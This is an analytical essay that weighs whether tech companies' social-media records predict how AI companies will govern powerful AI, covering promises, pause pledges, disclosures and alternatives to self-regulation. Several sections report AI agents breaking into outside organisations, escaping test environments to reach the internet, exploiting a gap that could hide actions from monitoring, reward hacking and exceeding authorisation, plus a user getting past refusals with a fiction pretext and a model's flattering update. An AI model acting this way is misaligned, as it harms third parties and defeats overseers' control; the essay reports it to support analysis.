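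About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who do not know how to check an adviser's history. Neither dismissals nor public records were enough to drive offenders out of the industry. This is a reason to doubt that reputation will keep AI companies honest, although large AI companies attract far more scrutiny than a local adviser does.

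### Companies that reformed

Some companies do change. Fahlenbrach and colleagues mention a Goldman Sachs executive who remembered the 1998 crisis and in 2004 got permission to replace some of the bank's short-term borrowing with longer loans. Credit Suisse came through the 2008 crisis relatively well, and one of its senior executives credited lessons from 1998. But Credit Suisse came close to failing in 2023, so lessons from one crisis may be forgotten before the next, or may not apply to it.

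These examples concern financial risk. Siemens, the German engineering company, is a better example of reform after misconduct. In 2008 it paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities for bribing officials in many countries. It replaced most of its top managers, hired hundreds of compliance staff and accepted an outside monitor for four years. Writers on corporate crime often cite it as a company that really changed. Because it did so after police raids, prosecutions and fines, and under outside monitoring, it is evidence that companies can reform under pressure but gives little support to the idea that they reform when left alone.

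Executives' statements are much weaker evidence. Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2008, and in March 2008 *The New York Times* quoted him as saying, "We learned a ton in '98". Lehman collapsed six months later. Goldman's longer loans were more convincing because the bank paid for them in good times, before anyone forced it to.

### What a record is worth at different stakes

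How much a bad record should matter depends on what happens if the judgement is wrong. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 will commit serious misconduct if the public relies on them to govern powerful AI. Sixteen of those 20 have a bad record from an earlier business, and so do 16 of the other 80. The companies that will commit misconduct are therefore four times as likely to have a bad record (80%) as the others (20%). Half of the 32 companies with a bad record will commit misconduct, so a bad record raises the probability of misconduct from 20% to 50%.

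Suppose the public gains 1 unit from relying on a company that behaves well and loses *L* units from relying on one that does not. If *p* is the probability of misconduct, the average result is (1 − *p*) − *pL*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1/(1 + *L*). If the loss is twice the gain, *p* must be below one third. If the loss is 20 times the gain, *p* must be below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

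| What the public knows about the company | Probability of misconduct | Worth relying on at *L* = 2? | Worth relying on at *L* = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a bad record | 50% | No | No |
| It has no record either way | 20% | Yes | No |
| It has a clean record | 6% | Yes | No |

The last row describes a company that went through the earlier test and passed. It comes from the 68 companies without a bad record, four of which will misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic never ran a large social network, so they belong in the middle row, unless their conduct in AI moves them up or down.

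With these numbers, the record changes the decision only when the stakes are moderate. Between *L* = 1 and *L* = 4, it makes sense to rely on an unknown company but not on one with a bad record. Above 16, even a clean record is not enough. So people who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe hardly need the history of social media to reject self-regulation, and that history matters more to people who think AI is about as dangerous as social media was.

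The 20% is invented and the factor of four is almost as arbitrary, but the two studies give some idea of how large the factor might be. Banks that did badly again were about 1.6 times as likely as the rest to have had a bad 1998. For the advisers, the equivalent figure is about five. Starting from 20%, a factor of 1.6 gives 28% and a factor of five gives 56%. Both are far above 4.8%, but 28% would pass the test at *L* = 2. The strength of the evidence therefore matters a good deal when the stakes are low, but hardly at all when they are high.

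The calculation also assumes that refusing to rely on a company does no harm. If refusing caused a harm of 1, perhaps because a worse company took its place, the limit at *L* = 20 would double to about 9.5%. A company with a clean record would then pass, but an unknown one would still fail.

### Hindsight and guilt by association

Defenders of the companies can object that events look more predictable after they happen. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, and they judged that outcome to have been more likely than the others did. Someone who knows what happened in Myanmar may likewise overestimate how clear the danger was in 2015.

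Much of the objection about hindsight fails because documents from the time show what companies already knew, including things they concealed. Activists warned Facebook about Myanmar before the massacres, and Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica's data more than two years before the public did.

Selective memory is harder to rule out. Critics remember the warnings that came true, but a company with tens of thousands of employees also receives many that don't, and outsiders rarely learn what share it acted on. The same companies also run email, maps and cloud storage for billions of people, mostly without scandal. A company that large would probably have some scandals even if it were well run. Suppose 60% of good companies of Facebook's size would end up with a bad record, instead of 20%, and the figure for bad companies is still 80%. A bad record would then raise the probability of misconduct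 only from 20% to 25%. Conduct that well-run companies seldom engage in, such as misleading users about their privacy, therefore deserves more weight than the number of scandals.

Critics blame companies such as Anthropic for things that other companies did. The adviser study partly supports the complaint that this is guilt by association. Firms in the same industry, under the same regulators, differed widely and consistently in their conduct, even after the researchers allowed for the firms' type of business. If Oppenheimer's record is only weak evidence about USAA's conduct, the same should be true of Meta's record and Anthropic's conduct.

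But an industry's record is still relevant when the public knows nothing else about a company. In the example, it belongs in the 20% starting probability, which should be higher for an industry where many companies have behaved badly under similar pressures. Multiplying that figure by four as well would treat other companies' misconduct as Anthropic's own. Critics who say that "Big Tech" has shown what it is like often make this mistake.

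### Whether companies have learned

Technology executives sometimes say they have learned from social media and will be more careful with AI. In *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media?*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein draws nearly the opposite conclusion from what they know. Bernstein distinguishes careless people, who cause preventable harm because they fail to pay attention, from reckless people, who know they are likely to cause harm and go ahead anyway.

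She thinks Facebook was careless at first and later reckless. It may have meant well when it designed its features, but after learning from its own research that they were hurting teenagers, it chose growth. In her view, AI companies were reckless from the start, because their founders had discussed the dangers for years. OpenAI even set itself up as a nonprofit because it understood what commercial pressure could do.

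Bernstein's main example is chatbots with human-like personalities. AI developers had long worried that such chatbots could make people emotionally dependent. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her son's suicide, alleging that one of its chatbots had driven him to it. Character.AI and others promised safeguards. Later Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who had talked at length with ChatGPT about suicide and learned to get around its refusals by saying he was writing fiction.

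Whether a company was careless or reckless matters for predicting its conduct as well as for assigning blame. A careless company might change when it sees evidence of harm, but Bernstein argues that nobody should expect a reckless one to regulate itself, because it has already seen the evidence. If she is right, a company that says it has learned from Facebook can't later claim that it didn't know about the potential harm.

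Bernstein's argument is convincing about companies that knew of a specific harm and did nothing, but much less convincing about every AI company from its first day. Knowing that a technology could be dangerous is different from knowing that a particular product will probably hurt people, and a company may develop something risky while taking serious precautions. Surgeons know the dangers of surgery, and that knowledge makes them safer. She also moves from Character.AI's promises to OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI cannot break promises that Character.AI made. And a lawsuit contains allegations, which a court may reject.

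So a company's response to a danger matters more than its knowledge of it. Delaying a profitable product or paying for a safeguard that no law requires is evidence of learning. A company that identifies a danger in its own documents and then releases the product unchanged fits Bernstein's description.

### Libra

American lawmakers have already used the social media record to refuse Facebook's entry into another field. On June 18, 2019, Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra. The House Financial Services Committee's *An Examination of Facebook and Its Impact* (2019) describes a plan in which bank deposits and short-term government securities would back every unit. An association in Geneva, initially made up of Facebook and 27 other members, would govern the currency, and people would spend it through a Facebook wallet in Messenger and WhatsApp.

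In July the committee's chair, Maxine Waters, and four colleagues wrote to Facebook asking it to stop work on Libra until Congress had examined it. They cited Cambridge Analytica, fake accounts that spread terrorist propaganda, and lawsuits over housing discrimination, according to Vanity Fair's *Congress Calls on an Immediate Moratorium on Zuckerberg's New Cryptocurrency*. They also warned that Libra could become too big to fail (The Block's *Facebook execs receive another letter calling for a halt in Libra development*).

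At a Senate hearing that month, members of both parties asked why anyone should entrust such a project to a company with Facebook's history (Fortune, 2019). Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat, compared Facebook to a toddler with matches who had burned down the house repeatedly and "called every arson a learning experience" (Senate Banking Committee's *Brown Opening Statement at Facebook Hearing* (2019)). Mike Crapo, the committee's Republican chair, called Facebook's goals "commendable" but worried about the company's reach and its use of data (SIFMA's *Senate Banking Committee Hearing on Facebook's Digital Currency*).

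Many of the objections to Libra had nothing to do with Facebook's past. Community bankers pointed out that holders might all try to cash it in at once, as in a bank run, with no deposit insurance. Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised concerns about money laundering and financial stability as well as privacy. The French and German governments said that power over money belonged to nations and that no private company could claim it. A draft bill in the House would have kept every large platform out of finance, whatever its record. By October 2019 seven of the founding members had left, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal.

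The project changed its name to Diem, scaled its plans back to a coin tied to the dollar, and banned anonymous transactions, but it never launched. In January 2022 it sold its assets to Silvergate, a bank in California, for $182 million (DW's *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*). Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said that a senior regulator had called it the best-designed project of its kind that the US government had seen, but that federal regulators had made clear it could not go ahead (Diem Association's *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* (2022)). David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, wrote in 2024 that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had told Powell that approving it would be "political suicide". Marcus admitted that he had heard this second-hand, as Ledger Insights reports, and both he and Levey had an interest in blaming politics.

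The lawmakers were right to bring up Facebook's record on privacy. The currency could have let Facebook combine what people bought with what it already knew about them, and the House committee complained that Facebook had not explained how it would protect financial data. Cambridge Analytica was direct evidence of how Facebook treated personal data and what it told users when something went wrong. After the New Mexico verdict of 2026, the lawmakers' suspicion looks better founded than it did at the time.

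Facebook's record was much less relevant to whether people would rush to cash in the currency. That risk depended on the reserves and on who could inspect them. In March 2023 USDC, a digital dollar with similar backing from a company with no social media history, briefly fell below 90 cents because $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank. It recovered after regulators protected the bank's depositors.

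Refusing the project in 2019 seems justified, because Facebook was asking for a great deal of trust before it had answered basic questions. The case for refusing in 2022 is weaker. If Levey's account is accurate, the project had dealt with many of the regulators' concerns by then, and companies have less reason to fix a design if doing so does not improve their chances. But a good design does not show that its owner will keep to it. Diem never operated, so there are no results to show whether the refusal prevented a disaster or deprived people of cheaper payments.

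Meta, formerly Facebook, returned to digital currency in 2026 with a more modest plan, using stablecoins issued by other companies. It began a trial in the spring (Kubinec, 2026, *Elizabeth Warren seeks information on Meta's latest stablecoin plans*), and by August it was offering stablecoin payments to creators and advertisers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta Ads introduces stablecoin payment options*). In May, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Zuckerberg that lawmakers had opposed Libra "for a good reason" (The Block, *Senator Warren presses Meta over stablecoin trial ahead of 2026 rollout plans*). She argued that Meta could still harm competition and privacy by favouring one company's currency on its platforms (Senate Banking Committee, 2026, *Warren Probes Financial Stability, Illicit Finance, and Consumer Protection Concerns*). But Meta no longer controls the reserves, so users have to trust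 it with less than they would have under Libra.

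## How AI companies have kept their promises and reported their failures

Frontier AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, so outsiders no longer have to judge them only by what Facebook or the banks did. As evidence about a company's own conduct in AI accumulates, it should outweigh the analogy, and this can happen quickly. In the hypothetical group of 100 companies, a bad record from an earlier business raised the probability of misconduct from 20% to 50%. Suppose a company with that record then keeps three promises, each of which a good company is twice as likely to keep as a bad one. Each kept promise halves the odds of misconduct, so they fall from 1:1 to 1:8, a probability of about 11%. For a company with no earlier record, the probability would fall from 20% to about 3%, low enough to justify relying on the company even if the loss from misconduct were 20 times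 the gain from good conduct.

A promise that costs nothing to keep has no such effect, because bad companies keep it as often as good ones do.

### Promises to governments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

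OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was 53% and Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who steals them to run it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply 17%.)

These scores could be too low or too high. Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, although the companies had never promised to publish most of this information and have good reasons to keep some of their security measures secret. But they also gave credit for a useful step even when the company did something that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them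 because they made no such models. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company would want to advertise. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real power.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding set of promises. They agreed not to develop or deploy AI systems if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarizes the agreement, which also required them to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. When that summit took place in February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. Under this strict test,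 a company that did most of what it promised would still fail.

By late 2025 twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because AI companies have had much less time than airlines to develop these practices. But any of the companies could have scored at least 54% by matching the best of its competitors' commitments on every criterion.

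Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' promises and found many of them too vague to check later. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. This is the fault Hawley described, of promising only to try. Laws that require a company to follow its own framework, as California's does, could make the problem worse by giving the company a reason to keep the framework vague.

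The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

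| Company | Large social platform? | Score on White House commitments | AI Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | No | 80% | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Did not sign | F |

The two companies without a social media record did best on both measures, as expected if the argument from the record is right. But OpenAI beat Google by only two questions out of 30, and six companies are too few to establish a pattern. Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek also received an F, although neither has run a social network.

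The index has two larger weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume their official reports are true. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades leave out everything that happened that summer.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The industry's best-known promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023. Anthropic pledged to stop training any model that reached a specified level of capability unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new, more flexible policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

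Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument, from the new policy, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a "significant lead" over competitors, or if there were strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust precautions, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*.

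The argument depends on how much one company's pause would change what the others do. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, and everyone else's models would together add 10. A pause would remove the 2 points, so it would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from the other models above 12. That could happen if Anthropic's safety research protects people from rivals' models as well as its own. But Anthropic is a poor judge of this, because it stands to lose a great deal of money by pausing.

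Anthropic also had powerful rivals already when it made the pledge. The pledge was valuable because it was meant to hold even when keeping it required a large sacrifice. Anthropic kept it until February 2026, but that is weak evidence of integrity, because the company gave it up before having to sacrifice much. In its favour, the company announced and explained the change.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and they want Anthropic to restore its pledge. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.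 His claim goes further than the wording of Anthropic's policy, which still describes safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more cautiously that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

Anthropic has kept at least one promise even though it lost a Pentagon contract by doing so. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it would not allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless criticized the company's military work. When journalists asked Dario Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic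 cannot see how a customer uses its model, it cannot be sure that the customer respects those limits.

### How companies reported their agents' break-ins

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

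On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that code from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

| When it happened | Company | What its agents did | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Breached three organisations | Anthropic, on July 30 | Up to four months |
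| July 11–13 | OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on July 16 | Three days |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Got onto the internet from a closed training environment | OpenAI, by September 25 | Five days at most |
| Various dates | OpenAI | Unauthorised activity that affected more than 100 organisations | OpenAI, by October 23 | Not known |

Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its research, told CNBC in October 2026 that AI companies were doing better than social media companies had done. The speed of these disclosures supports her view. Facebook took more than two years to tell its users about Cambridge Analytica. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published outside investigations the same day. By contrast, a judge found that Facebook's search for other misused data was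 deliberately ineffective.

The table is still a flattering sample, because it can include only incidents that somebody disclosed. It also measures most delays from the day of the incident. Measuring from the day the company found out would be a better test of honesty, but often only the company knows that date. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. If OpenAI really did not know for a week that hundreds of its own agents had broken into another company, it was not hiding anything then, but it had very poor control of its test.

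The last row may matter most. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and found these incidents. It then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, which was embarrassing and exposed it to lawsuits, so the disclosure is decent evidence of candour. The late discovery also suggests that nobody had noticed most of this activity at the time.

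### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice since the Hugging Face attack. It announced the first pause on August 18 and also moved resources to safety (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026; Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI says that pause lasted two weeks. The second began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

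During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network and resumed training on October 1. It also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and reported it to the developers, who released a corrected version.

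In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to make public in October. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

No law required this restraint, and OpenAI lost time in a close race because of it. It also bears on Anthropic's argument that pausing alone is futile. OpenAI paused twice without waiting for its rivals, and by November 19 it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*. But a company can survive an 11-day pause to repair a leak much more easily than an open-ended pause to solve a scientific problem. Both pauses also came after an accident, so they show that OpenAI responds to failures it can see, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop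 for a danger that had not yet caused trouble.

Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust because they cannot see which training runs OpenAI stopped, what it carried on doing, or how GPT-6.1 Astra did in the tests. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier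 developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Outsiders can at least test the models companies release. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan began publishing the results of 17 safety benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. This is relevant to the Hugging Face attack because METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

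That suggests OpenAI's newest model is better behaved, though 25 scenarios are not many and a model may behave differently outside a test. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so confirmation from someone without such a connection would be stronger evidence. The benchmarks also rank the companies differently. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time.

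### Meta's chatbots and Grok's images

Two owners of social platforms have had failures with AI that closely resemble their earlier ones. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages approved by the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them and said they had been a mistake.

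Several departments had approved these rules, so they were unlikely to be one employee's accidental error. In January 2026, Reuters reported on court filings in which New Mexico alleged that Meta's child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots for minors, and that Zuckerberg had overruled safety recommendations. Meta accused the state of citing documents selectively. If the state is right, Meta again disregarded warnings from its own staff.

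After the rules became public, Meta retrained its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, announced new controls for parents, and in January 2026 suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. In August Judge Biedscheid made the ban on romantic conversations with teenagers legally binding in New Mexico. The case also shows how little a compliance score can reveal, since Meta had earned its point for protecting children on evidence from 2024, less than eight months before Reuters published the rules.

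xAI's failure was more public. In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in its replies. Unlike a private chatbot, Grok combined an image generator with a network that could spread what it made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group has a long-running dispute with X, which once sued it, and an estimate from a sample is uncertain. Even a tenth of that number would be very large.

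On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still use Grok to edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Several days later, xAI said it had blocked these edits. In February, Reuters reporters tested Grok with pictures of themselves, and it still produced sexualised versions in most cases, even when they told it that the person had not agreed. Several governments opened investigations. By the summer, the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and the company did not answer the institute's survey.

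A smaller incident involved automated enforcement, a long-standing complaint about social platforms. On October 17, 2026, the day of the "No Kings" protests, Meta's systems took the organisers' Instagram account offline. Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, reports that some users suspected political censorship. Meta's spokesman said within a day that a security system had mistaken the account for a bot, because someone was using it with a Claude tool to read many profiles and posts. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Meta can check it.

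These cases support the argument from the record, because a critic who knew only how Meta and X had run their social networks could have guessed roughly where their AI products would go wrong. The same critic would have had much less reason to predict the attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out by agents from a company that had never run a large social network.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Critics blame advertising for much of what went wrong with social media, so OpenAI's decision to sell ads is a useful test of whether the two industries' incentives are converging. In 2024 Sam Altman, its chief executive, called advertisements a "last resort". In February 2026 OpenAI began testing them on American adults using its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads clearly, to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers and to keep conversations private from advertisers. It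 also said it would not show ads near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. That partly answers Belli's question about what a chatbot will advertise to someone who has just told it a secret.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the company began testing advertisements and explained why in *The New York Times*. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but she worried that advertising revenue would give the company a growing reason to change those rules later, as Facebook had changed its early promises about privacy. Anthropic's pledge to pause somewhat supports her view, because it lasted only until the company decided that competition had made it too great a disadvantage.

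OpenAI had a reason to please its users too much even before it sold advertising. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with almost anything. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the update did well in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI withdrew it within days and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. The mistake resembled Facebook's 2018 change to its feed, but OpenAI corrected it much faster and explained it in public, perhaps because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the product.

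Meta has gone further towards the old model. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries, although it says it excludes subjects such as religion and health. OpenAI still earned most of its money in 2025 from subscriptions and sales to businesses, which give it a reason to make ChatGPT useful as well as absorbing. Outsiders can check one of its promises fairly easily by comparing answers to the same questions on accounts with and without advertisements, but they have no comparable way to find out whether OpenAI's managers have started to set targets for how long people spend on ChatGPT.

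## Who else could be in charge of powerful AI

The best reply to the argument from the record is that distrust of AI companies is not enough reason to put someone else in charge. Whoever decides how to develop powerful AI instead will have a record too. Taking a decision away from a company with a 50% chance of misconduct helps only if the replacement would behave better or do less damage. Critics who count Cambridge Analytica against Meta should therefore count comparable failures against a government or an international agency.

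### A government-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AI at least as capable as people through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* that the government would have to take charge because no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies.

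A government has no advertisements to sell and no share price to protect, and voters can remove its leaders. It could also replace several competing teams with one. But governments have a poor record on security. Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the design of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In 2017 hackers published a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed for breaking into Windows computers, and other attackers used it in an attack that disrupted hospitals across England.

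Governments also mislead people about privacy. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that it was collecting their phone records. Clapper apologised and called his answer a mistake.

In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its products, and the administration then banned the export of its newest models, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks to comply, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. So the government can quickly hold back a company's model,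 but this doesn't show that it would hold back its own. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use because it was a separate company, and a state laboratory probably could not have refused. The commission's plan also relied on contracts with private AI companies, so the public would still have depended on them.

### An international body

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that AI far beyond human ability would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An international body could restrain a race between countries, which no national regulator can do.

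The nuclear record is mixed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency gained stronger powers after that failure. The American government later wrongly claimed that Iraq had revived the programme, but the agency reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of this.

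Inspectors might be able to find the data centres that train frontier models, because training takes enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Finding a stolen copy of a finished model would be much harder, since it fits on a few disk drives.

### Open release

Some people would rather spread power by publishing models' weights, so that anyone can run and alter them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued for this, and in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker suggested that wide distribution might address AI's risks better than regulation. Open release partly answers Belli's complaint that outsiders can check only what companies let them see, because researchers can study an open model without permission. People can also run it without sending their conversations to anyone.

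Amodei replied that open models are not enough to spread power, because a few owners still control the computers and chips needed to use them on a large scale, as The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* reports. Open release is also irreversible. Meta cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT the day it discovers a dangerous flaw. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The public still has to rely on Meta to test the model properly before publishing it.

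LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into shutting out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He worked at Meta, which had invested heavily in open models, so both sides had money at stake. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic maintains it has never advocated a ban on open models.

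### A halt or a slowdown

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Prominent researchers signed it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. The laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on superintelligence, and no leader of an AI company had signed it by the end of that month.

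Scientists have sometimes paused their own research voluntarily. In 1974 biologists suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, had agreed on precautions. But few laboratories could do that work, and they had no investors waiting for a return. A halt to AI development would also leave companies in control of the models they already have. Someone would have to enforce it, so the records of governments and international agencies matter too.

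In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not call for a pause. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, which is much easier to endorse than a pause.

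In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

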